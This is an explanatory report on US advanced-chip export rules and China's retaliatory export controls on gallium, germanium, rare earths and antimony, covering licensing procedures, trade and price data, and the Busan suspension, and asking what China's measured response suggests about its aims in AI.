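# China's mineral export controls, US chip rules and the Busan truce: what restrained retaliation shows about aims in AI

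## Chips, critical minerals and the question of China's aims

The United States and China each supply goods that the other cannot easily replace. American and allied companies design the most advanced chips and build much of the equipment for making them. China refines most of the world's gallium and rare earths, metals used in magnets, lasers and power electronics. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted China's access to advanced chips, in part to slow its work on artificial intelligence (AI). Between 2023 and 2025 China responded to those limits, and later to US tariffs, with its own export controls on gallium, germanium, rare earths and other materials. In October 2025 the two governments agreed at Busan, South Korea, to suspend some of their measures for a year, and they have since extended the suspensions into January 2027.

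China's retaliation looked measured. China often required licences where it could have banned sales, and it paused some of its harshest measures as part of a deal. This could mean that the country wants only limited gains, in AI as elsewhere, but the same conduct fits other explanations. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what the chips and minerals are used for.

### What the US rules restrict

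Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of calculations on large amounts of data, and the finished model needs more calculations for every answer it gives. Graphics processing units (GPUs) and a few related kinds of chip do this work quickly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). High-bandwidth memory, stacked close to the processor, supplies data fast enough to keep it running. A developer with fewer or slower chips can still build AI models, but each one takes longer or has to be smaller.

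The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and administers export controls, issued the first of the three main rules on 7 October 2022. The rule, described in BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), required sellers to get an export licence, meaning government permission before shipment, to send China the most powerful processors or parts for a supercomputer. They also needed a licence to equip Chinese factories that made advanced logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, working memory at 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. BIS would refuse this licence by default if a Chinese company owned the factory. It also tightened the rules on foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List, the list of foreign organisations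 to which controlled US items may not go without a licence.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors, responded by making versions for China that passed data between chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, which kept them under the limit. The rule of 17 October 2023 ended this workaround. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the rule dropped the test of connection speed and restricted any chip that exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for performance density, roughly the computing power packed into a given area of chip. It extended the licence requirement to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, so that a Chinese firm could not buy through a foreign subsidiary. BIS also placed controls on more chipmaking tools and added 13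 more organisations to the Entity List.

On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended export controls to high-bandwidth memory, 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and put 140 more organisations on the list, including Chinese toolmakers and chip factories. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) gives two objectives, which are to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare and to impair its effort to build its own chip industry. The second objective is much broader than keeping particular weapons out of Chinese hands, which matters for judging what China was retaliating against.

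The US has since both loosened and tightened its chip rules. In August 2025 BIS approved sales to China of the H20, a scaled-down Nvidia chip, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that on 16 November 2026, while President Trump was on his way to China for talks, the administration announced new limits aimed at overseas data centres and chip smuggling.

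### Gallium, germanium and the rare earths

Producers recover nearly all gallium, a metal, while processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium, which contains about 50 parts of gallium per million. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a chapter of the US Geological Survey's yearly review of mineral supply, lists lasers, light-emitting diodes, solar cells, telecommunications equipment and military electronics as uses of the metal's two main compounds, gallium arsenide and gallium nitride. Nothing else works as well in many of the military uses. The world produced only about 900 tonnes of primary gallium in 2025, and US manufacturers used about 19 tonnes.

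Germanium comes mostly from zinc ores and, in China, from coal. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026), from the same review, lists optical fibre as its largest US use, followed by infrared lenses, then semiconductors and solar cells, then radiation detectors. Tolcin names China as the leading producer but gives no percentage, because most producers do not publish their output. FP Analytics (2025) puts China's share of refining at 60%, which is best treated as a rough estimate.

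The rare earths are 17 elements, fairly common in the Earth's crust but seldom concentrated enough to mine at a profit. *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026) lists the heavy ones as terbium, dysprosium and the elements up to lutetium, and geologists usually include yttrium. Chinese rules also have a "medium" category for slightly lighter elements such as samarium and gadolinium. Permanent magnets account for about 95% of rare-earth consumption by value. The strongest contain neodymium and praseodymium, both light rare earths, often with a little dysprosium or terbium to improve performance. Heavy rare earths therefore matter even in small quantities, and the US imported only roughly 100 tonnes of their compounds and metals in 2025. Every recorded US import of terbium and lutetium between 2021 and 2024 came from China.

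The table gives China's share of world output at each stage. The gallium figure is Schnebele's, and the figure for all rare-earth mining is calculated from the tonnages in Johnston's *Rare Earths* (2026). The rest, apart from the germanium estimate, are from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The 2024 figures are from its *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, and the 2025 refining figure is from its *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026).

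| Material and stage | China's share of world output |
|---|---|
| Gallium, primary production | 99% (2025) |
| Germanium, refining | about 60% (estimate published in 2025) |
| All rare earths, mining | 69% (2025) |
| Magnet rare earths, mining | 60% (2024) |
| Magnet rare earths, refining | 91% (2024), 85% (2025) |
| Permanent magnets, manufacture | 94% (2024) |

China's hold on critical minerals is strongest in processing. The United States mined 51,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, the second most in the world, and was a net exporter of the concentrated ore, but it still relied on imports for 67% of the rare-earth compounds and metals it used. China's strength in processing extends to other metals. It mines only 2–8% of the world's copper, cobalt and nickel, according to *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute,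 but refines 76% of the cobalt and 47% of the copper.

China dominates rare-earth refining partly because rare earths are so chemically similar that separating them takes many steps, specialised equipment and a lot of practical experience. *China strikes at West's softest rare earths spot*, on the trade site Mining.com, cites an estimate of a couple of dozen separation and refining experts in the United States, Europe and Japan together, against thousands in China. Gallium production depends more on a country's other industries. Zhang (2023), in *China's export restrictions on germanium and gallium shake up global order*, notes that China is the largest producer of aluminium and coal, so its companies can extract gallium and germanium from material they already handle. Subsidies also helped, as did China's willingness to take on polluting work that richer countries were glad to give up. None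 of these advantages is permanent, and China's share of rare-earth refining has already slipped. But Zhang thought that building a separate supply chain for gallium and germanium alone could take years and cost the United States and its allies over $20 billion.

### How much of this reaches AI chips

Very little gallium or germanium goes into AI processors, which are silicon chips. Gallium is used mainly in power electronics, radio equipment and infrared sensors. Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC add germanium to the silicon in their most advanced processors to improve performance, but Tom's Hardware's *China's rare earth export restrictions threaten global chipmaking supply chains* puts the amount at around a gram for each 300-millimetre wafer, the disc from which a manufacturer cuts many chips. At the average European price for 2025 that Tolcin reports, $4,100 a kilogram,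 a gram costs about $4. Chipmakers may not be able to do without germanium, but at that cost per wafer they can outbid almost any other buyer.

Data centres, the buildings that house the processors, use more minerals, including gallium, rare earths and large amounts of copper and silicon. The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030* cites an IEA estimate that the growth of data centres by 2030 will require gallium equal to 11% of total demand in 2024, and rare earths equal to 3%. A long shortage could raise costs and delay construction, but it would not affect the processors already installed.

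Carmakers and the defence industry have much more to lose. The IEA estimates that the broadest Chinese controls, those of October 2025, would put $6.5 trillion of yearly production outside China at risk if fully enforced, including over $3 trillion in the car industry. It also lists data centres among several other vulnerable sectors. Weapons makers are exposed more by a lack of substitutes, above all for gallium chips, than by the sums involved. Chinese mineral controls therefore affect American AI mostly indirectly, by hurting carmakers and military suppliers, which may lead the US government to loosen its chip rules to get those industries relief.

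### From measured conduct to limited aims

Calibrated retaliation is a response to another state's measure in which a government chooses the scope, timing and severity so that it answers the measure without using all its leverage. Limited aims are goals that stop short of dominating or crippling the rival, such as security, market access or the removal of particular restrictions. Outsiders can observe much of a government's calibration, but they have to infer its aims. A government with very large ambitions may retaliate carefully, and one with modest ambitions may overreact.

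The argument from China's conduct to its aims goes like this:

1. China responded to US measures and did not start the exchange.
2. It used less leverage than it had.
3. What it did can be undone.
4. A state with larger aims would have acted otherwise.
5. So China's aims, including its aims in AI, are limited.

Each step needs separate support in the record. Evidence that China moved second, for instance, would not show how severely it could have retaliated.

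On minerals, the dates suggest that the US started the dispute. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which writes and administers the country's export controls, announced licensing for gallium and germanium in July 2023, nine months after the first US chip rule. Ifri (2023), the French Institute of International Relations, remarked at the time that a direct response had been slow to come. The answer is less clear if the dispute is dated from earlier. The Congressional Research Service traces the US tightening back to 2018 and links it to a 2014 Chinese policy for building a world-leading chip industry, and to the military use of civilian technology. China's own account also complicates the idea that it was retaliating. Zhang reports that Chinese authorities described the 2023 controls as standard international practice aimed at no particular country, which, taken literally, would mean they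 were not retaliation.

It is harder to establish that China left leverage unused, because its 99% market share overstates what it could do. Schnebele lists several countries, including Germany, South Korea and Kazakhstan, that probably still have idle gallium plants, with a combined capacity of about 100 tonnes a year. That is five times what US manufacturers use, though restarting old plants takes time and money. Sources also disagree about how much tighter restrictions would have hurt China. Zhang thought China would lose little, since exports of both metals earned less than $100 million in 2022. Ifri expected broad restrictions to damage China's own industries, perhaps more than their targets, and to push customers to find other suppliers. Both may be right, since Zhang was counting lost sales and Ifri lost market position. If Ifri is right, China could not have used some of its remaining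 leverage without doing itself too much harm.

MOFCOM can withdraw or suspend a licensing rule at short notice, but doing so does not restore the production that some carmakers lost in 2025, when magnet shortages forced plants to slow down or close temporarily. A suspended rule also stays on the books and can return when the pause ends, so suspension makes a measure look moderate while preserving it as a threat.

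The argument depends mostly on the claim that a more ambitious state would have acted otherwise, which nobody can observe. Supporting that claim requires an account of what such a state would have done in China's place. It might have cut off all gallium in 2023, but it might also have waited, which may have been the better plan for a country that still depended on foreign chips and chipmaking tools. Restraint can distinguish a less ambitious state from a more ambitious one only if the more ambitious state would have lost too much by imitating it. This is the idea behind what political scientists call a costly signal.

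China might use its mineral controls only to win relief from particular US rules and still want a great deal from AI, so even a sound inference about its aims in trade would not establish its aims in AI. Its 2014 chip policy set the goal of a world-leading industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030, and a US official quoted in the 2022 BIS announcement said China had a similar goal for AI by the same date. These goals do not refute the claim that China's aims are limited, because a country can lead an industry without dominating it. But they predate all the mineral controls in question, and China could pursue them fully while granting every gallium licence requested.

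## How a Chinese export licence tightens and loosens supply

China controls mineral exports mainly through licensing. Once MOFCOM lists a material, exporters need a licence to ship it abroad, and officials can make that licence easy, slow or impossible to get without changing the law.

### The legal basis

China's legislature passed the Export Control Law in October 2020. The law covers dual-use items, meaning goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Article 1, in the English text in China Justice Observer's *Export Control Law of China (2020)*, gives the law's purposes as safeguarding national security and interests and meeting international obligations such as the non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction. "Interests" is a broad word, and Article 48 goes further by making retaliation lawful: it allows countermeasures against any country that abuses its own export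 controls to China's detriment.

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) can retaliate without saying so. The day after the US chip rule of 2 December 2024, it issued Announcement 46, which in principle bars gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), a translation of the announcement by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, mentions security and non-proliferation but not the US rule. China gives much the same official grounds whether or not it is retaliating, so they are little help in working out its aims.

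More detailed regulations on dual-use items took effect on 1 December 2024. The text in CSET's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026) lets MOFCOM and other departments revise the control list without having to consult companies first. With the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet, MOFCOM can also control an unlisted item for two years at a time, or ban exports of an item to a particular country, organisation or person. None of these steps needs a vote in the legislature. A Reuters report, carried by Inside Retail Asia as *Why are China's rare earth controls rattling exporters* (2026), counted 29 new or expanded control measures after the 2020 law, compared with six between 2015 and 2020.

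### One application, from filing to answer

Suppose a Chinese refiner agrees to sell 100 kilograms of gallium metal to an American company that makes wafers for lasers. Gallium metal has needed an export licence since 1 August 2023. The refiner, not the American company, has to apply for it through MOFCOM's online platform, according to *Navigating China's export control license application*, a guide from the Canadian government's Trade Commissioner Service.

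The exporter submits the contract, a technical description or test report, identity documents for its managers, and a certificate naming the end user and the end use. The American company must state that the use is not military, and MOFCOM may also ask for certification from the US government. The end user must promise not to change the use or pass the gallium to anyone else without MOFCOM's permission.

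MOFCOM then has 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide. Under the earlier procedure a gallium licence could take 60 working days or more, according to Mondaq's *China releases latest export control measures on gallium and germanium*. A decision can still take longer than 45 working days from filing, because the count starts when MOFCOM accepts the application, which may be after the filing date, and stops while officials consult experts or inspect the exporter or end user. No limit applies if the case goes to the State Council, as it must when an export would significantly affect national security and interests. The regulation sets no penalty for a late decision and does not treat silence as approval.

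If MOFCOM approves, the exporter usually gets a single-item licence, which is valid for up to a year and allows one shipment of that item to that end user. If MOFCOM refuses, it must notify the exporter in writing, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons. The exporter can ask for an administrative review, and the result is final.

Many applicants get a question or hear nothing. *Navigating China's Rare Earth Export Controls*, by Johnson and Triolo, says that MOFCOM sends applications to other ministries, each of which may ask for more information, and that applicants often never learn why. In a 2025 Financial Times report, carried by DatamarNews as *China Demands Sensitive Information in Exchange for Rare Earth Exports, Companies Warn*, Pratesi of the loudspeaker maker B&C described sending extra information about its magnets because otherwise officials "just set your papers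 aside and wait".

In a European Chamber of Commerce survey, 40% of companies said approval took longer than the official limit (Daily Sabah, *EU firms look for new suppliers amid China's export checks*). In the same survey, 39% complained of a lack of transparency and 12% received no reason for a refusal (Il Sole 24 Ore). The Chamber lobbies for these companies, and those with problems may have been more likely to respond, but the complaints are consistent with the gaps in the regulation.

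It is hard to tell whether a particular delay is deliberate. Exporters posted 135 public compliance enquiries to MOFCOM in 2025, compared with 43 in the previous six years combined, so its staff may have been overworked. The ministry has since advertised more jobs that could involve export-control work. American exporters also complain of delays and unclear procedures under their own government's licensing system, according to a survey of 31 companies in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026). A slow licence is therefore weak evidence of political pressure, though a sudden change in speed after a political dispute is stronger.

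### What a general licence changes

A general licence lets an exporter make many shipments to approved customers, for up to three years, without applying for each one. To get one, an exporter must have a working system for checking its own compliance, a record of exporting the item, and fairly stable sales channels and end users. The American wafer company would benefit if it had bought from the refiner for years, but probably not if this were its first order.

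MOFCOM (2025) confirmed in December 2025 that it had approved some general licences for rare earths. A Reuters report, published by The Financial Express as *China issues first batch of streamlined rare earth export licences*, described them as year-long permits for individual customers. The regulation allows terms of up to three years, and exporters with shorter licences must apply again sooner. In June 2025, when shortages were hurting carmakers, China issued licences lasting only six months to suppliers of the three largest US carmakers, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China issues temporary rare earth export licenses to top US automakers*.

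MOFCOM can also halt a general licence if it decides that the end use, the destination or the security situation has changed significantly. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) therefore overstated the Busan deal when it described a Chinese commitment to "effectively eliminate" controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. A general licence makes a control much less burdensome, but the exporter still needs the government's permission.

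### From mild to severe

The mildest form of control is to list an item and process applications normally. The 100 kilograms of gallium reach the American company a couple of months late, and the refiner applies again for the next order.

MOFCOM can tighten supply without announcing it, by reviewing licence applications slowly. The refiner files the same documents and hears nothing for five months, while the wafer company uses up its stock or pays more elsewhere. After China and the United States agreed a tariff truce in Geneva in May 2025, China stayed in the deal but delayed export licences for rare earths, according to *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. MOFCOM can also speed up licences just as quietly, and it bargains over doing so. In October 2026 its spokesperson offered to keep easing rare-earth licensing for Europe and asked for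 European help with licences for Chinese organisations in return, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026).

With stricter end-user checks, officials might ask the wafer company for photographs of its production line and the names of its customers. If the company did not cooperate, MOFCOM could put it on a watchlist. The refiner could then no longer use a general licence to supply it, and would have to submit a risk assessment with each application, with no time limit on the review. A separate control list allows MOFCOM to prohibit sales to a named company. By June 2026, MOFCOM had recently added ten US organisations to this list, including two rare-earth mining firms, according to Global Times' *China improves reporting system for strategic mineral export control violations* (2026).

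The first clause of Announcement 46 bans exports to military users and for military uses. It stops a shipment of gallium to a defence contractor, and also one to a civilian company that plans to use the gallium in military radar. The clause applies to every dual-use item and remains in force, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirmed. Many military uses of gallium have no good substitute, so this fairly narrow ban affects some of the customers with the fewest alternatives.

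Under a ban on one country, the laser-wafer company cannot get the gallium either. The second clause of Announcement 46 imposed such a ban on American buyers from the day of publication, although the words "in principle" left room for exceptions. *China Export Control Update* (2025), from the law firm GvW, gives the example of a German firm that could not legally resell Chinese gallium wafers to a civilian American chipmaker. MOFCOM has suspended this clause, so such sales are possible again, subject to the ordinary licensing rules.

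China's export controls reach furthest under Article 49 of the 2024 regulation, which allows MOFCOM to control foreign-made products that contain Chinese materials or depend on Chinese technology. The law firm Covington, in *China Promulgates New Dual-Use Export Control Regulations* (2024), compared this power to US rules that cover foreign goods with enough American content or technology.

MOFCOM used the power most broadly in October 2025. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (translated by CSET, 2025) would have required foreign companies to get Chinese permission to export certain magnets and other products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the product's value. Officials would have reviewed applications case by case if the goods were for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. The notice did not cover gallium, but under a similar gallium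 rule, a Japanese company that made wafers from Chinese gallium could have needed MOFCOM's permission to sell them in America.

These settings range from mild to severe in law, but a milder one can cut supply more. Carmakers ran short of magnets in 2025 because China began requiring a licence for each rare-earth shipment that April, even though it had not banned rare-earth exports to any country. A ban on exports to one country might do less damage if traders can get around it. Judging how much leverage China held back therefore requires data on licences and shipments as well as the published rules.

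### Three meanings of "reversible"

A government can suspend a rule quickly. In November 2025 MOFCOM suspended the October package, including Notice 61, less than a month after announcing it. Two days later it suspended the second clause of Announcement 46. The October package is now suspended until 10 January 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026).

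Getting shipments moving again takes longer, because suspending the ban on gallium sales to the United States only restored the licence requirement. The latest extension, reported in Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), runs from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027. That is about 42 working days, and MOFCOM has 45 to review an application. MOFCOM could therefore accept the refiner's application on the first day, meet its deadline, and still answer after the ban had returned.

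Suspending the rule cannot undo some of the damage, because companies have already disclosed information in their applications. Johnson, who advises companies on supply chains in China, says applicants have had to hand over chemical compositions, processing methods and customers' identities. Their competitors could use this information, and it could help officials see which foreign companies depend most on Chinese supply.

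Markets also recover slowly. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010–2011, prices and trading relationships took nearly two years to settle after supply resumed. Triolo, Johnson's co-author, argues that the 2025 rules changed how companies view Chinese supply whether or not China enforces them, so a suspended rule remains a threat.

Tariffs and Entity List designations are easy to suspend as well, but they differ on the other two tests.

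| Measure | Suspending the rule | Resuming trade | Undoing the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese licence requirement or ban | Quick, by notice | Slow if each shipment still needs a licence | Disclosed information and lost production do not come back |
| Tariff | Quick, if the government has the authority | Immediate, and trade can continue at a higher price while the tariff applies | The government can refund duties, but not lost customers |
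| Entity List designation | Quick, by a new BIS rule | Immediate for goods under no other control, but advanced chips still need a licence | The listed company may already have replaced its American suppliers |

An importer who pays a tariff does not need official approval for the sale, so a tariff gives the government less control over individual companies than a licence does. The Entity List is much closer to the Chinese system, because sellers must apply for a licence from BIS, which often presumes it will refuse. US licensing can also require disclosure to a foreign government. Some applicants must ask their Chinese customer to get an end-user statement from MOFCOM, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*.

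The US government also kept a rule available as a threat by suspending it. On 29 September 2025 BIS issued its affiliates rule, which extended restrictions to firms owned 50% or more by companies on its lists. EY (2025) reported that the United States agreed to suspend the rule for a year from 10 November rather than repeal it. The US government paused this rule while openly aiming to slow China's AI development, so China's pause of its own rules is weak evidence that China's aims are limited.

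## Gallium and germanium: from licences to a ban on the United States, 2023–2024

Between July 2023 and December 2024, China went from requiring export licences for two metals to banning sales of several materials to the United States. It did so in five steps, three of which came within about a week of a new American or allied limit on chip technology.

### The five steps

The table pairs each step with the foreign measure China may have been answering. The lag is the time between the two announcements, and the notice is the time buyers had before the Chinese rule took effect.

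| Chinese step | Preceding foreign measure | Lag in days | Scope | Notice | Basis for the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium and germanium, 3 July 2023 | US chip rule, 7 October 2022; Dutch controls on chipmaking tools, the previous week | 269 from the US rule; 7 or fewer from the Dutch | Licences for 14 products, all destinations | 29 days | Inference; officials denied targeting any country |
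| Graphite, 20 October 2023 | US chip rule, 17 October 2023 | 3 | Licences for nine items, all destinations | 42 days | Inference from timing |
| Rare-earth technology, 21 December 2023 | Same US rule | 65 | Ban on exporting magnet-making technology | Unclear | Weak inference |
| Antimony and superhard materials, 15 August 2024 | Same US rule; no closer match | 303 | Licences, all destinations | 31 days | Weak inference; officials denied targeting any country |
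| Announcement 46, 3 December 2024 | US chip package, 2 December 2024 | 1 | Ban in principle on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US; stricter checks on graphite | None | Strong inference; the notice names the US but no US measure |

Chinese officials were careful not to link the mineral controls explicitly to US chip rules. Global Times' *China imposes export restrictions on antimony and related items* (2024) reported that MOFCOM denied the antimony controls targeted any country. Officials had said the same about gallium and germanium a year earlier. Even Announcement 46, which singles out American buyers, does not mention the US chip package.

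People close to the government were less careful. In July 2023 Global Times' *China's move on niche metals export control 'not targeting' any country* (2023) quoted a researcher at an academy under MOFCOM, who said that anyone who objected to the controls should first say how they felt about Western limits on chips and lithography machines. The state-owned China Daily also pointed to the Dutch controls, according to South China Morning Post's *China curbs a ‘potential bargaining chip’ to counter US-led semiconductor ban*. Outside observers mostly agreed that China was retaliating. The law firm Winston & Strawn wrote in *China Places Export Controls on Raw Materials Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023) that the first step looked "calculated to respond" to American and allied chip controls.

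The very short lags suggest planning. MOFCOM could hardly have drafted a licensing rule for nine graphite items in three days, or Announcement 46 overnight. It probably had both more or less ready and chose when to publish them. The timing is therefore good evidence that the controls were meant as a signal, but it does not show that the US rules were the only reason for them.

For two of the steps, even the timing is poor evidence of retaliation. China banned the export of rare-earth magnet technology in a general revision of its technology catalogue, which Registration China's *China Export Controls* describes partly as a way to protect domestic firms and their intellectual property. The antimony controls had no obvious trigger. DIGITIMES reported a widespread view that China was retaliating for American, Dutch and Japanese chip limits, while Trivium China's *Beijing rolls out antimony export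 controls* (2024) called the motive unclear and suggested that China might be preparing to retaliate against future sanctions.

### What licensing did to exports and prices

Foreign buyers stocked up in July 2023, before licensing began, and China's exports of wrought germanium more than doubled from the month before, to 8.63 tonnes. In August China exported no wrought germanium or gallium because exporters were still waiting for permits, according to Mining Weekly's *China exported no germanium, gallium in Aug after export curbs* (2023). The first gallium licences arrived about two months after the controls began. They covered sales only to companies that would use the metal, not to traders, according to Fastmarkets' *China grants gallium, germanium export licences*.

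According to the 2025 predecessor of Schnebele's gallium chapter, leaving out traders made it difficult to rebuild stocks outside China, even though exports recovered in 2024 as MOFCOM granted licences. Traders hold the stocks that buyers use when supply stops, but they cannot name an end user until they have found a customer.

Sources differ on how far exports recovered. Fastmarkets' *China’s tighter gallium, germanium export controls* (2024) describes gallium shipments as close to their historic volumes until a steep drop in October 2024, but CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* emphasises that average monthly exports fell significantly after August 2023. Germanium exports clearly did not recover. By Tolcin's figures, China exported 36.7 tonnes of the metal in the first nine months of 2023, 18.8 tonnes in the same period of 2024 and 7.5 tonnes in the same period of 2025. The rush to stock up inflated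 the 2023 figure, so normal trade fell by less than these figures suggest.

Gallium became much more expensive outside China. The Rotterdam price rose from $250–265 a kilogram on the last trading day before the announcement to a peak of $550–600 in spring 2024, according to Fastmarkets' *Markets largely adjusted to China’s germanium, gallium, graphite export controls* (2024). Inside China the average price rose from $240 in June 2023 to $380 a year later, when the Rotterdam price was $500–600. A shortage caused by export controls should produce a gap like this, because sellers cannot freely move metal from the cheaper market to the more expensive one.

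Creamer Media's *China's exports of critical minerals recover after curbs imposed* (2024) suggests that China also wanted to keep prices low for its own refineries and factories. If so, the policy did not work for gallium, whose price in China slipped 9% in August 2023 but by October 2024 was 75% higher than before the controls. For germanium, the effect of licensing is harder to separate from that of demand. The European price rose from $1,350–1,400 a kilogram to $2,100–2,200 by July 2024, but most of the increase came months after the announcement, and Fastmarkets linked it to a tight supply of raw materials and good demand within China.

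The graphite controls had little effect on prices. China exported 43% less flake graphite in the first five months of 2024 than a year earlier, but demand was weak and the market was oversupplied. Buyers allowed three months for delivery instead of two. The price in Europe rose about 15% from just before the announcement to July 2024, which traders attributed partly to freight costs.

By contrast, a licensing rule that gave a month's notice and named no country nearly stopped China's exports of antimony, a metal used in flame retardants, batteries and ammunition. Exports averaged about 3,500 tonnes a month from January to September 2024 and fell to 42 tonnes in October, the first full month of licensing, according to S&P Global's *China responds to US restrictions with export ban on select critical minerals* (2025). Klochko's *Antimony* (2025) records that the price rose from $8.91 a pound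 in July to $17.50 in November. Both changes came before China banned sales to the United States.

### The ban, and the metal that still got through

Announcement 46 barely changed direct trade in gallium and germanium, because Chinese customs had recorded no exports of either metal to the United States since licensing began 16 months earlier. A European trader told Fastmarkets that China had "just officialized something that they were already doing". Three days after the ban, the Rotterdam gallium price was still $470–550, unchanged since early November. It then jumped, and by mid-December was at its highest since 2011, according to CSIS.

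Direct sales of Chinese gallium and germanium to the United States stopped in August 2023 and did not resume, while other countries got licences after a delay. The usual account, in which China began with mild licensing and later moved to a ban, is therefore misleading for American buyers. They could still get some of both metals indirectly. US customs recorded 1.1 tonnes of Chinese-origin gallium and 4.5 tonnes of germanium between the start of licensing and October 2024, some of which may have come from stocks that European traders had bought before the controls.

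Announcement 46 introduced legal liability for anyone, in any country, who passed Chinese-made items of these kinds to an American. Under the 2023 rules, a foreign company that refined Chinese scrap into metal probably counted as the end user and could then sell to an American customer. After the announcement, a Japanese or German supplier had to consider whether an order from the fairly small US market was worth losing its Chinese supply.

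Many sellers found ways round the ban. Reuters' *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China’s export ban* (2025) found that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, more than in almost all of the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, and each has a single smelter, one of which reopened only that April. The Thai subsidiary of a Chinese producer shipped at least 3,366 tonnes of antimony products to a Texas company in six months, about 27 times as much as a year earlier. The shipping records do not prove that the raw material was Chinese, but no other source for so much antimony is obvious.

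The quantities of gallium were small enough to hide. Levi Parker, the head of an American metals company, told Reuters that he got about 200 kilograms a month from China. A shipping company relabelled the packages as iron, zinc or art supplies and sent them through another Asian country. That would come to 2.4 tonnes a year, about an eighth of what US manufacturers use. Parker wanted 500 kilograms a month but thought larger shipments would draw attention.

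The next table shows how much gallium, germanium and antimony reached the United States by any route. The gallium figures come from Schnebele, the germanium figures from Tolcin, and the antimony figures from Klochko (2026), in *Antimony*. The 2025 figures are estimates.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium metal imports, kg | 11,400 | 11,000 | 25,000 |
| Gallium arsenide wafer imports, kg gross | 163,000 | 152,000 | 110,000 |
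| Germanium metal imports, kg | 22,000 | 21,000 | 7,000 |
| Germanium dioxide imports, kg of germanium | 14,000 | 11,000 | 17,000 |
| Antimony oxide imports, tonnes | 14,000 | 24,000 | 39,000 |
| Gallium, average import price per kg | $365 | $439 | $580 |
| Germanium metal, European price per kg | $1,392 | $1,991 | $4,100 |
| Antimony metal, price per pound | $5.49 | $10.24 | $25 |

In July 2025 Reuters expected US imports of all three materials to match or exceed their level before the ban. Imports of antimony oxide and gallium metal easily did so, but imports of germanium metal fell by two-thirds, and extra imports of germanium dioxide made up for less than half of the loss. By April 2025 American manufacturers were reporting "acute" shortages of critical minerals, particularly germanium, according to S&P Global.

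The gallium figures make the supply look better than it was. The wafer trade was worth $120 million in 2025, compared with $15 million for the metal, and wafer imports fell by about a quarter. Hart and Funaiole report in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* that China's exports of unwrought gallium to the world fell by 94% in 2025. The metal that reached the United States came mainly from countries that recover gallium from manufacturing scrap, which they would not have without Chinese gallium. Some of these imports may also be one company moving the same material back and forth between its plants in Canada and the United States.

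China suspended this part of the ban in November 2025, but gallium shipments to the United States did not recover much. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, said in its fourth-quarter 2025 results that it generally got export permits for Asia and Europe but had received none for the United States.

### A model of a complete cut-off

A full gallium and germanium embargo could cost the United States $3.4 billion of output in a year, with a range of $1.7 billion to $9 billion, according to *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024), by a US Geological Survey team led by Nedal Nassar. Gallium alone accounts for $3.1 billion, or about 0.013% of the US economy, and germanium alone for $0.4 billion.

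The model first removes China's net exports from the world market (159 tonnes of gallium in 2022), less whatever stocks and idle plants elsewhere could replace. It then finds the price at which the remaining supply meets demand. If the price is multiplied by *r*, buyers outside China purchase *r*^ε times as much as before, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. The team estimated ε at −0.53 for gallium, so a 1% price increase reduces purchases by about 0.5%. A complete cut-off multiplies the price by about 2.6, and 2.6^−0.53 is roughly 0.6. Buyers outside China therefore get about 40% less gallium, and the model assumes that the United States loses the same share.

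The second stage models how the US economy, divided into 405 industries, would adjust. It calculates the pattern of output closest to the original that the remaining gallium can support. The cuts begin in the part of the chip industry that uses gallium and spread to its customers, such as makers of circuit boards and car electronics. Nearly half of the total loss stays in the chip industry. Higher prices cause only 6% of the total loss, and the rest comes from goods that companies cannot make.

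This is why a small trade can matter a lot. The modelled gallium loss is more than 20 times the value of all the gallium metal and gallium arsenide wafers the United States imported in 2024. Germanium matters less because other countries have more of it. Stocks could cover the loss of up to 58% of China's germanium exports without a shortage.

The model assumes a cutoff of supply to the whole world, whereas Announcement 46 banned exports only to the United States and left Chinese metal on sale elsewhere. The model is therefore not an estimate of what the ban would cost, though it is often taken for one. Rerouting would make the real loss smaller, but strict enforcement of the re-export clause could make it larger, since American buyers would then lose more than their proportional share. CSIS cites a loss of $8 billion from a gallium embargo, which is close to the model's upper estimate and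 well over twice its central one.

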